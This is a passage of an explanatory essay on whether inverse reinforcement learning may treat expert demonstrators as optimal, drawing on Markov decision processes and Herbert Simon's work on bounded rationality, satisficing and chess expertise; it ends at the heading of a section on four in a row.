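# Treating Expert Demonstrations as Optimal When Learning from Human Behaviour

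## Learning from demonstrations and the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program acquires a skill, or an estimate of someone's goals, from records of behaviour such as a driver's routes, the joint movements of a robot arm or a series of card payments. The demonstrator is whoever or whatever produced the records. Engineers use demonstrations when they cannot write down what they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of two fields that infer preferences from choices, repeat the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, which has no ready formula for success. To specify good driving, a designer would have to list every behaviour that matters, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, and then decide exactly how much more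 a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

What a program can conclude from watching someone depends on how well that person chooses. Much of the field assumes that the demonstrator chooses optimally, meaning that no other behaviour would have served the demonstrator's goals better. This assumption is usually defended on the grounds that the demonstrator is an expert, but an expert is someone who reliably outperforms novices at a task, which doesn't establish how close the expert comes to the best possible choice. Determining whether outperforming novices gives any reason to assume optimality, and in which tasks, first requires some formal background.

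### Decisions, rewards and optimal policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of choice over time with five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the decision maker can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s;
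- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on what happens next.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is the total discounted reward that it earns on average. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, and its value V satisfies an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957:

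V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The best attainable value in a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The expression in square brackets is the long-run value of a single action, usually written Q(s, a), and an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state. This is a demanding standard because the policy must do at least as well as every alternative, including those nobody has ever tried, with each future consequence weighted by its true probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines the suboptimality gap as the highest expected reward that any policy could earn minus the expected reward of the observed policy, so the gap is zero only if the observed policy is optimal.

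In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the program searches for a good policy by trial and error. This works well for chess because a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw fully specifies the goal. Programs that trained by playing against themselves, without a demonstrator, overtook the best human players. The approach runs into trouble on tasks where nobody can supply the reward function.

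### Two uses of the same demonstrations

A set of demonstrations is a list of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. A learner can use it in two ways.

Imitation learning aims to learn a policy. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation by reducing the average mismatch between predicted and demonstrated actions. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) give the full objective in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*. It needs neither a reward function for the demonstrator nor an assumption that the demonstrator maximises one. A poor demonstrator still harms this learner, but because the policy copies poor actions rather than because it relies on a false assumption of optimality.

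Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) its standard form, which is to find the reward function an actor is optimising from measurements of the actor's behaviour over time. Their abstract refers to "observed, optimal behavior", so the problem assumes from the start that the actor is optimising something. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the demonstration-by-expert assumption and defined it as the assumption that the observed behaviour maximises the sum of rewards. The term therefore equates being an expert with being optimal. A person who is deliberately teaching may violate the assumption on purpose.

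Inferring a reward function can be more useful than copying actions because a policy fits the circumstances in which it arose, while a reward function can still apply when they change. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason, and Rawat and Rust give the example of car taxes in Denmark. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long, and with so little variation, that past purchases alone cannot show what buyers would do under a lower tax. A group of economists therefore estimated what buyers want and simulated their choices under other tax rates. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of also estimates preferences. Google Maps used 110 million trips and a model with 360 million parameters to estimate travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality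 of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The demonstrators in that case were travellers in general rather than people chosen for their expertise.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a reward

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Take a finite set of states, let the reward depend on the state alone, and number the actions so that the observed policy always takes action 1. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ for the table under some other action a, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

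(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. The product of the last two factors is the list of values that the demonstrator gets by carrying on as observed. The first factor compares where action 1 leads with where action a would lead. So the condition amounts to this: deviating for one step never takes the demonstrator to better places on average.

If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. All behaviour is then optimal, whether the driver goes to the office or circles the car park. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, lists this as the basic defect of using the condition on its own. Ng and Russell called the defect degeneracy. To choose among the rewards that fit, they added preferences for rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best action by a wide margin, are limited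 in size, and are mostly zero. These are sensible rules of thumb, but they come from the designer, and nothing in the demonstrations supports them.

Many reward functions besides zero are consistent with the same optimal behaviour. Choose any number h(s) for each state and add γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) to the reward. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so the expected discounted total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state, and the optimal policy stays the same. But Rawat and Rust show that if the transition probabilities change, the original and altered rewards can lead to different optimal behaviour, and the reason for wanting a reward function was to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Counting the unknowns also shows that a policy can't determine the reward, since 10 states and 4 actions give 40 rewards to find, while a complete description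 of the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers.

This ambiguity remains even when the demonstrator is optimal. Without the assumption of optimality or a replacement for it, the demonstrations rule out no reward function. Someone who always picks the best option under a reward R behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option under −R. A learner that assumes nothing about how choices relate to goals therefore cannot distinguish a person who loves tolls and chooses well from a person who hates tolls and chooses badly. The learner needs some assumption that links behaviour to reward, and optimality is the simplest candidate, which explains a good deal of its popularity.

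### A toll road

Suppose a driver pays a $4 toll to take a road that is 15 minutes faster than the free one. If the driver values time at w dollars per hour, the time saved is worth w/4 dollars. If the choice is optimal, w/4 is at least 4, so the driver values time at $16 an hour or more.

That is only a lower bound, and it fits a driver whose w is $16 as well as one whose w is $200. If the same driver refuses on another day to pay $6 for the same saving, optimality gives an upper bound of $24, so w lies between $16 and $24. Assuming optimality lets us treat every choice as an inequality, and enough inequalities determine a preference.

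Now suppose the driver did not know about the free road. Then we cannot infer w from the payment, which could mean a w of $2 or $200, because the driver took the only road they knew about. Or suppose the driver knew about the free road but wrongly believed that it took 40 minutes longer. The driver's reasoning is correct given that belief, but the payment shows only that w is at least $6. The camera at the toll booth records the same event in each case.

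Economists usually close this gap by also assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They also describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and inferred what the players believed about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. An analyst can therefore infer either preferences or beliefs from choices by assuming the other. A behavioural cloner needs neither assumption, because it learns to take the toll road at this junction without estimating w.

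Many methods use a softer link between behaviour and reward, the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

The constant β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches optimality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a demonstrator as "noisily expert". Some versions, such as the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), use the immediate reward in place of Q. If β = 1 per dollar, a driver with w = 20, who gains $1 by paying the toll, pays 73 percent of the time, while a driver with w = 12, who loses $1 by paying, pays 27 percent of the time. Seeing one payment therefore favours the first driver by about 2.7 to 1 but no longer rules out the second.

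The softer model does not remove the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust give a reward that fits any record of behaviour perfectly under a model of this kind, namely the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes each action. The softer model also doesn't help with the driver who has never heard of the free road, because it treats mistakes as occasional slips and this driver pays every morning.

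### From "better than a novice" to "optimal"

Bergerson (2021) gives a short version of the defence from expertise in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that infer rewards from several interacting agents. Bergerson notes that early IRL methods often assume that expert demonstrations are optimal. The review's definition of expert behaviour cites a 1990 paper by Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist best known for the view that people choose with limited information and computing power. Under this definition, a demonstration is expert when the agent reaches solutions through "computations or information unattainable or unavailable to a novice". Bergerson then equates "this assumption of value-based optimality" with the economist's ideal of always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

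Bergerson criticises the optimality assumption at some length, and never says outright that experts are optimal because they satisfy the definition. One example in the criticism is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No single utility function makes both choices optimal. Still, the definition appears between two sentences about optimality, where a justification would go, and a reader can easily take it for one. We should therefore ask whether the definition could justify the assumption.

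The argument would need two steps. The first is to conclude that someone with an advantage over a novice is an expert. This is mostly true by definition, but Bergerson's wording covers the means and leaves out the results. An astrologer also performs computations that a novice cannot. The advantage has to show up in performance, so reliably outperforming novices is the better test, and the first step holds if we use it.

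The second step is to infer that an expert demonstrator is optimal. This doesn't follow from the definition, because an expert only has to do better than novices, while an optimal demonstrator has to do at least as well as every possible policy. If the best policy for a task earns 100 points and a typical novice earns 40, demonstrators who earn 60 and 99 are both experts, although their suboptimality gaps are 40 and 1. Inferring optimality requires an extra premise about the task, for instance that it is simple enough for a practised person to solve completely. That is true of noughts and crosses but not obviously true of most things people hire experts to do, and only evidence about the particular task can show whether it holds.

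Expertise and optimality are also judged by different standards. People recognise experts by public results, such as games won or patients cured, whereas optimality in IRL is defined by the demonstrator's own reward function, which the learner does not know. A taxi driver with twenty years' experience who takes the toll road certainly knows about the free road, so expertise removes the ignorance that spoiled the earlier inference. But the driver may still choose badly out of habit or by misjudging the morning traffic. If the passenger is paying the toll, the choice might be optimal and still reveal nothing about how much the driver values their own time.

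### The assumption in current research

The assumption that the demonstrator is optimal still appears in work published long after 2000. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states the goal of IRL as finding a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Kim and colleagues describe a single optimal demonstrator as the typical assumption and offer an alternative. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces both cloning and IRL as ways of using "expert demonstrations", and warns that demonstrations alone cannot identify the reward.

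Work that starts from a weaker assumption sometimes ends up treating the demonstrator as optimal. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) assumes that the expert follows the Boltzmann model, then derives that this expert earns the highest expected return of any policy under the learned reward. The proof relies on the fitted policy putting all its probability on the demonstrated action, which a Boltzmann demonstrator with a finite β never does when there is more than one action to choose from.

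He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that IRL assumes optimal or near-optimal expert behaviour, and then apply a Boltzmann-like version of it to the payment records of real fraudsters at Ant International, a payments company. "Expert" here means whoever produced the data. Each action is a payment, with its card, device, amount and waiting time, and the learned reward attaches weights to patterns such as switching to a new card on the same device after a rejection. Whether the fraudsters act optimally hardly matters when the team generates artificial fraud to train detectors, since a detector should recognise clumsy fraud too. It matters more when analysts read the weights as fraudsters' preferences, because a habit that gains the fraudster nothing would also get a positive weight.

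In other papers the expert is software, which changes what "expert" implies. Gawas and colleagues separate human experts, who draw on experience and context but can be inconsistent or biased, from algorithmic ones, which are solvers or hand-written rules. Algorithmic experts are either task-optimal, meaning they solve their mathematical model exactly, or approximate, meaning they stop at a time limit or once the answer is provably close enough to optimal. Researchers often treat the approximate answers as optimal anyway, they note. In their experiments, on a clinic that must accept or refuse patients as they call, solver answers within 2 percent of the best helped learners about as much as near-exact ones and took roughly half the computation.

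Even an exact solver is optimal only for the problem it is given. In the clinic study, one expert knew in advance which patients would call. Its decisions were the best possible in hindsight, yet learners trained on them did worse than learners trained on an expert that had to plan under uncertainty, as the clinic's receptionist does. With an algorithmic expert, the problem is known, and there is often a proven bound on how far the expert's decisions fall short of optimal. Neither is available for a human expert, so researchers can estimate how close people get to the best choice only from tasks in which someone can work out that choice independently.

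## Simon on what stays constant in human behaviour and what expertise changes

Herbert Simon doubted that anyone could work out the best choice in most of the tasks people face. He gave his reasons in *Invariants of Human Behavior* (Simon, 1990), a survey for the *Annual Review of Psychology* that Bergerson cites for the definition of an expert. In it, Simon asked what psychologists can hope to find that stays the same across people and situations. Expertise matters to that question because years of practice change much of what people do, and Simon wanted to know what practice does not change.

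### Why an adaptive creature has few constants

Physicists can measure the speed of light once and use the figure everywhere. Simon expected psychologists to find few such constants, because people adapt to their surroundings. The better a creature adapts, the less its behaviour reveals about how it works inside. For example, someone who walks to work in Venice and later drives to work in Houston changes their behaviour without changing as a person, so a record of their travelling speed mostly reflects the two cities.

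Simon's earlier essay *From substantive to procedural rationality* describes the extreme case. Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough nutrients and a suitable number of calories. A standard calculation can find this diet from the prices and nutritional contents of the available foods. If the shopper finds it too, an economist can predict the purchases knowing only the shopper's goal, and nothing else about the shopper. Simon called such behaviour substantively rational, meaning that it suits the goal within the limits set by the environment. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from suitable deliberation, whether or not it achieves the best result. The expert-optimality assumption is that demonstrators are substantively rational. It lets a learner ignore how the demonstrator thinks, treat the behaviour as the product of a goal and an environment, and solve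 for the goal.

Simon looked for constants in how people fall short of the ideal shopper. He expected most of them to be "laws of qualitative structure", which describe how a kind of system is organised and contain few or no numbers. The germ theory of disease is one such law. A doctor who accepts it looks for a microbe, although the theory doesn't specify which microbe or how many.

The broadest such law in the 1990 article concerns physical symbol systems, meaning anything that can take in, store, combine and compare symbols and act on the result. A symbol is a physical pattern that can stand for something else. Simon held that a system can behave intelligently if and only if it is a physical symbol system, and that brains and computers both are. This thesis is contested, but the argument about experts depends on only one part of it: a brain, like a computer, takes time over each step and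 can carry out only a limited number of steps.

### Why even chess is out of reach

Chess has a best move in every position, and a known procedure would find it. The procedure starts from all the ways the game could end, marks each as a win, a loss or a draw, and works backwards on the assumption that each side always picks what is best for itself. In *Herbert Simon's Decision-Making Approach*, a review of Simon's work on decisions and expertise, Campitelli and Gobet credit John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with the proof that this is the rational way to choose a move. They also give an estimate of 10⁴³ different chess positions. A machine that examined a billion positions a second would need about 3 × 10²⁶ years to examine them all. A practical program instead looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

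In his 1990 article, Simon argues that if exact calculation is impossible for chess, a game with 64 squares and six kinds of piece, it is impossible for nearly every practical problem, since practical problems have more options and vaguer rules. Intelligent systems must therefore use approximate methods for most tasks. This is what Simon meant by bounded rationality, which he treats as a law of qualitative structure that applies to both people and computers.

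The law covers most tasks but allows exceptions. In the earlier essay Simon insisted that people's inability to find the best answer is an empirical fact, not a logical necessity. It comes from how complicated the world is and how little computing power people have, so we have to check whether it holds for any particular task. A computer can solve the diet problem, for instance.

Simon compared the task environment and the person's computing capacity to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because neither explains behaviour without the other. An experiment in the earlier essay illustrates this. People watch a random sequence in which 70 percent of the symbols are X and 30 percent are O, and earn a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. The best policy is to predict X every time, which is correct 70 percent of the time. Almost everyone instead looks for a pattern and ends up predicting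 X about 70 percent of the time, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent correct. A theorist who studied only the environment would wrongly expect people to predict X every time. The tendency to look for patterns helps explain why they don't, but explaining why they choose X about 70 percent of the time also requires knowing how often X appears in the sequence.

### Satisficing

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what the classical model of choice requires of a person. They must know all the options and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. They must also be certain how they value those consequences, now and in the future, and be able to compare them on one consistent scale.

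Simon had begun to doubt this model during a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and kept disagreeing about how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to the textbooks, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the recreation administrator as a place where children play with help from adults. Each judged spending by a more immediate goal whose results were visible. Both were experienced professionals, and a program that inferred a reward function from either one's budget would probably have recovered that administrator's immediate goal.

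Simon replaced the classical model with one that has two parts, search and satisficing. People don't start with a complete list of options, so they have to search for them. As they search, they have some idea of how good an option they can expect, which Simon called an aspiration level, and they satisfice by taking the first option that meets it. Aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

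Selling a house shows when accepting the first good-enough option is optimal and when it is not. Suppose one offer arrives each week, every amount between $200,000 and $300,000 is equally likely, and each week of waiting costs the seller $2,000. If a seller has an offer of m dollars, the expected gain from waiting for one more offer, before subtracting the cost of waiting, is (300,000 − m)² / 200,000. The best minimum price is $280,000, where this gain equals the $2,000 cost. A seller who accepts the first offer of at least $280,000 nets $280,000 on average after waiting costs. A seller who accepts the first offer of at least $250,000 nets $271,000 on average, a suboptimality gap of $9,000.

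Both sellers are satisficers who follow the same kind of rule. The first is also optimal because that seller's aspiration level happens to be right. Simon had shown in 1956, using house selling as the example, that a search can be set up to stop where the cost of continuing equals the expected return. But to calculate the figure of $280,000, the seller has to know the range of offers and how likely each one is, and in most decisions people don't have that information. Simon thought the theory was valuable because it described a choice people could actually make.

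The difference matters to someone inferring preferences. The second seller takes every offer above $250,000 and refuses every offer below it. An observer who sees this and assumes the seller is optimal will conclude that a week of waiting costs the seller $12,500, when it actually costs $2,000.

### Recognition and search

The 1990 article also describes how people manage as well as they do with limited minds. One method is recognition, in which a familiar cue brings to mind what an expert has learned about it, as a certain rash brings a diagnosis to a dermatologist's mind. Simon roughly estimated that an expert has about 50,000 such cues in memory. The number comes from 1973 research on chess masters, and Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, call it an order-of-magnitude estimate, comparable to the vocabulary of a college-educated person.

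When people don't recognise a solution, they search for one, and they shorten the search with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to. Simon and Allen Newell asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles, and repeatedly saw them use a heuristic called means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and makes removing it a subgoal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the solver has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc can't move until the others are out of the way, so clearing them becomes a subgoal, which has subgoals of its own.

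Experts use the same methods as novices but have better knowledge to draw on. Simon's essay on procedural rationality describes a chess expert who seldom considers as many as 100 branches before moving, draws on a large stock of patterns and responses to them, and stops searching when a move looks good enough. Campitelli and Gobet add that expert physicists tend to work forwards from the information given in a problem, while novices work backwards from the goal. Experts also sort problems by their underlying principles rather than by surface features, as novices do.

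In 1990 Simon wrote that recognition and heuristic search "are not optimizing techniques". They reach a satisfactory answer with modest computation. Since recognition is the method that practice improves most, this description fits experts at least as well as anyone else.

### The chess experiments

Much of Simon's account of expertise rests on what chess players can remember after a brief look at a board. Short-term memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about seven items, one of the few numbers that psychologists have treated as a constant. Each item is a chunk, a pattern the person already knows. Someone who can repeat seven random letters can also repeat seven familiar words, or perhaps 35 letters. Learning to read has raised the number of letters they can hold about fivefold, while the number of chunks has stayed much the same.

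The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found the same effect in chess. He showed players a position from a game for about five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and players below master level did much worse. But when he asked players to choose a move, he found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, although masters considered better moves than weaker players did.

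Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur (a "Class A" player) and a beginner. They used middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, endgame positions with 12 to 15, and positions with the pieces scattered at random. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. A player who made mistakes looked again and started over, but the researchers gave up on this for the random boards because nobody could complete them. They later tested the same players on nine puzzle positions from master games, because the master had complained that some of the original boards came from the middle of an exchange. The results after the first look were as follows.

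| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct, middle game | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces correct, endgame | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Pieces correct, random middle game | about 2 | about 2.5 | about 3 |
| Share correct, puzzle positions | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Pieces in the first chunk, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Chunks recalled, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

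The master's advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random, so a better memory in general can't explain it. Remembering whole games doesn't fully explain it either. He recognised four of the nine puzzle positions within a second, but he recalled those only slightly better than the rest, at 83 percent against 79 percent.

To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed when players placed each piece and treated a pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. They checked this rule with another task, in which the players copied a position they could look back at. Pieces placed after a single glance tended to defend each other, stand next to each other and share a colour, and so did pieces placed in quick succession from memory. Pieces separated by a glance or a long pause were related in these ways little more often than they would be by chance. More than three quarters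 of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, which any serious player has seen hundreds of times.

Chase and Simon had expected stronger players to recall larger chunks but the same number of them. The master's chunks were larger, but he also recalled more of them. They suggested that he might have organised chunks into larger groups, or filled in some pieces from knowing where pieces usually stand. They tested only one player at each level, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

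The result for random positions also needed correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with such positions and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 17 times in 10,000. The one exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. The advantage is small, though. A player rated 400 points above an opponent on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, can expect to score about 91 percent against them, but recalls only about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a board from a real game.

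Gobet and Simon's preferred explanation for the small advantage of strong players on random boards was that someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will occasionally find one there by chance. They rejected the idea that strong players were just guessing more, because masters did not place significantly more pieces wrongly than weaker players. A computer program that learned patterns from real games and had no other advantage showed the same small improvement. The finding contradicts the textbook result that masters have no advantage on random boards, but it supports the theory of chunks, which predicts a small one.

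### How specific the expert's knowledge is

The psychologist Dennis Holding challenged the estimate of 50,000 patterns, arguing that masters could manage with far fewer if one chunk served for the same arrangement in either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this with mirror images. Their program learned patterns and their locations from several thousand grandmaster positions, and was then tested on its recall of new positions in their normal form and in three reflected forms. Averaged over different amounts of learning, it recalled 65.4 percent of the pieces in normal positions, 63.2 percent when the reflection swapped White's side of the board with Black's, 53.3 percent when it swapped left with right, and 52.5 percent with both reflections. Gobet and Simon then tested 25 human players, who also recalled reflected positions less well. They concluded that a chunk represents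 particular pieces on particular squares, and that the estimate of 50,000 was about right.

Except in the few positions where a player could still castle, reflecting the board doesn't change who should win, and the best move is reflected along with the pieces. An optimal policy would therefore play both versions equally well. The experiment tested memory, not choice of moves, so we can't conclude that masters play worse on reflected boards. But if masters choose moves by recognising patterns, as Simon believed, then their skill, unlike an optimal policy's, depends on having seen similar positions before.

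Parts of the original theory turned out to be wrong. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, a later study of chess memory, lists two of the main problems. If masters hold chunks in short-term memory, doing another task between seeing the board and rebuilding it should push the chunks out, but such tasks have little effect. Masters can also recall several boards shown one after another, which should exceed a short-term memory of seven items. *Expert Chess Memory*, which repeated the 1973 experiments, confirmed the two-second rule but found that masters used much larger chunks than the one master tested in 1973.

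Gobet and Simon's answer was template theory. When a player meets a chunk often enough, it develops into a template, a larger pattern in long-term memory with slots for the details that vary. A player who recognises the typical structure of a familiar opening, for example, could recall the fixed part as a unit and fill the slots with the details of the current game. Short-term memory then needs to hold only a pointer to the template, so ordinary capacity is enough. Campitelli and Gobet think this theory best explains experiments with expert chess players, physicists and programmers. Gobet helped to devise it, so their verdict is not neutral, but the theory does explain the results that the original version could not.

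### Constants of a profession or a period

Simon accepted in 1990 that if what people recognise depends on what they have practised, some regularities in behaviour will hold only among people with similar training. Psychologists can discover these regularities and use them to make predictions, but they should expect them to change when the training does. For example, chess masters recall about 80 or 90 percent of a position after seeing it for five seconds because it resembles the ones they play and study.

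The Nobel lecture describes a study in which Simon and a colleague asked executives to identify the main problem facing a company in a business-school case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, and manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. The facts of the case were the same for everybody, but the pattern was regular enough to predict an executive's answer from their department.

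Other regularities last until someone invents a better method. Simon reported some agreement that American firms held smaller inventories after they adopted formal procedures for calculating when to reorder stock. Competent managers from before and after the change would both count as experts by the standards of their time. A program that assumed both were optimal would wrongly infer that managers had become less worried about running out of goods, when they had changed how they calculated reorders.

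### Experts as refined satisficers

Chase and Simon held that experts have the same cognitive architecture as novices, with no larger short-term memory and no faster learning. In their view, experts differ in their knowledge, which takes about ten years of hard practice to acquire. The direct evidence about architecture was limited when Gobet and Simon reviewed it in 1996. They cited a few studies in which chess players showed no superiority outside chess, including one from 1927 in which masters beat other people only on tests that used chess material.

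Campitelli and Gobet conclude that experts can set a higher standard for what is good enough when making decisions, because they notice promising options early and waste less time on irrelevant ones. Experts are therefore "more refined satisficers than novices", but still not perfectly rational.

In the house example, refinement means a better aspiration level. An experienced seller who holds out for $275,000 clears $279,500 on average, only $500 less than the optimal seller and $8,500 more than the seller who holds out for only $250,000. For many purposes this seller is as good as optimal. But an observer who assumes that $275,000 is the optimal level will infer the wrong preference, concluding that a week of waiting costs the seller $3,125, which is 56 percent too much.

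### What Simon's article can support

By Bergerson's definition, experts reach solutions through computations or information that a novice lacks. This broadly fits Simon's account of expertise, in which stored patterns are information and knowing where to search changes the computation. The word "unattainable" goes too far if it refers to the novice's abilities, since on Simon's account novices have the same mental equipment but lack the practice. The emphasis on computation may also mislead, because de Groot's chess masters did not calculate noticeably more than weaker players, although later studies of how far experts search complicate that finding. Recognition can also produce its own errors.

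The article does not support inferring optimality from expertise. Simon says that the methods experts rely on do not optimise, and explains why no feasible method could do so in most tasks. Bergerson's reference list also includes Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), one of the two papers in which he first set out search and satisficing. In *From Bounded Rationality to Expertise*, Gobet recalls that Simon called perfect rationality a "fantasy", and leaves open how closely the very best experts approach it.

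A false assumption about how people choose can lead inverse reinforcement learning to the wrong reward function, even if it predicts their behaviour well. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge a theory by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose. His argument supports assuming optimality when a learner only needs to predict what an expert will do in familiar conditions, since the assumption may do that well, but it gives much less support when the learner needs to infer the reward function. Simon answered in the Nobel lecture that successful predictions often fail to separate the theories. Demand usually falls when prices rise, as it would if buyers maximised their utility, but it would also fall if they followed many other rules, because a higher price shrinks what they can afford. He added that a simplification works where it is nearly true. Physicists can ignore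 air resistance for a falling stone but not for a feather.

The most charitable reading of the citation is that experts do about as well as anyone can with limited time and computing power. In his Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that, in the long run, adjusting one's aspirations to experience might be equivalent to optimal choice once the time and effort of searching are counted. Experts are the most likely to fit this description because they have faced similar decisions many times, at least in tasks that stay stable and where they soon learn how their choices turned out.

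This reading makes the learner's task harder. If experts are optimal only after we account for the effort of searching and thinking, the reward function has to include a penalty for that effort, and the demonstrations don't show how large the penalty is. The seller who holds out for $275,000 might have been choosing optimally, given how tedious it would have been to work out a better figure. A learner that ignores the tedium will still attribute the choice to a week of waiting being expensive. Simon also offered the equivalence only as a possibility, and did not apply it to experts in particular.

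Simon does describe one group of experts who were optimal without any such allowance. In the experiment with the random sequence of X's and O's, nearly everyone tried to match the pattern and scored 58 percent. The only people Simon knew of who always predicted X were well-known game theorists who had taken the test at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He mentions them in a footnote without figures, so this is an anecdote, but it fits the theory. The task had two options, and the game theorists could work out the best policy in their heads, so their training was enough to make them optimal.

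## What experts can compute that novices cannot

An expert has a computational advantage when they can reach solutions, by recognition or search, that a novice with the same facts cannot. The game theorists at RAND had this advantage. Psychologists mostly study it in board games, where both players see the same position and know the same rules.

A strong chess player may choose better moves than a weak one by thinking of good moves immediately, judging more accurately who is winning in a given position, looking further ahead, or being less likely to overlook something, such as a bishop in the far corner. Limits on each of these abilities lead to different mistakes. A player who looks five moves ahead always ignores what happens on the sixth, while one who occasionally overlooks a bishop makes mistakes that vary from game to game. The Boltzmann model allows for occasional mistakes, but it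 treats serious ones as rarer than minor ones, even though an oversight as simple as missing a bishop can lose the game.

### Recognition or search

The dispute over which ability matters most goes back to the experiments that de Groot (1978) describes in *Thought and Choice in Chess*. Between 1938 and 1943, he gave players an unfamiliar position from a tournament or match game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if the game were their own. The finding that masters search about as much as weaker players comes from these verbal reports. De Groot also noticed that experts return to a move they have already examined and follow it further, which Campitelli and Gobet call progressive deepening.

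If masters search no more than other players, something else must explain their advantage. Gobet and Simon thought it was mainly recognition. They cited matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. He had less time for each move, but they judged that he played only slightly worse, which would be surprising if he relied mainly on calculation. Dennis Holding, who had questioned the estimate of 50,000 patterns, instead credited masters with better search, evaluation and general knowledge.

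Campitelli and Gobet later found a large difference in search when they used complex positions in *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004). The stronger players looked further ahead, searched faster and considered more positions, and the figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. In their review, they attribute the discrepancy to the type of position and the time available. With ten seconds to move, neither experts nor weaker players search much. In simple positions, experts don't look much further ahead than intermediate players even when they have time, which is sensible in a game played against the clock.

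*Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) reports a repeat of De Groot's procedure with two positions and 22 players, ranging from grandmasters to Class A. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and everyone searched much faster than the players in earlier studies, but the results still supported his overall account.

Recognition and search are hard to separate even in principle. Gobet and Simon proposed that search is partly repeated recognition, in which a player imagines the position after a move and recognises a pattern that brings the next move to mind. If so, someone who recognises more patterns will also search faster. To measure how much each ability contributes to skill, researchers need a game simple enough to model move by move but complex enough that looking far ahead helps.

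### Four in a row

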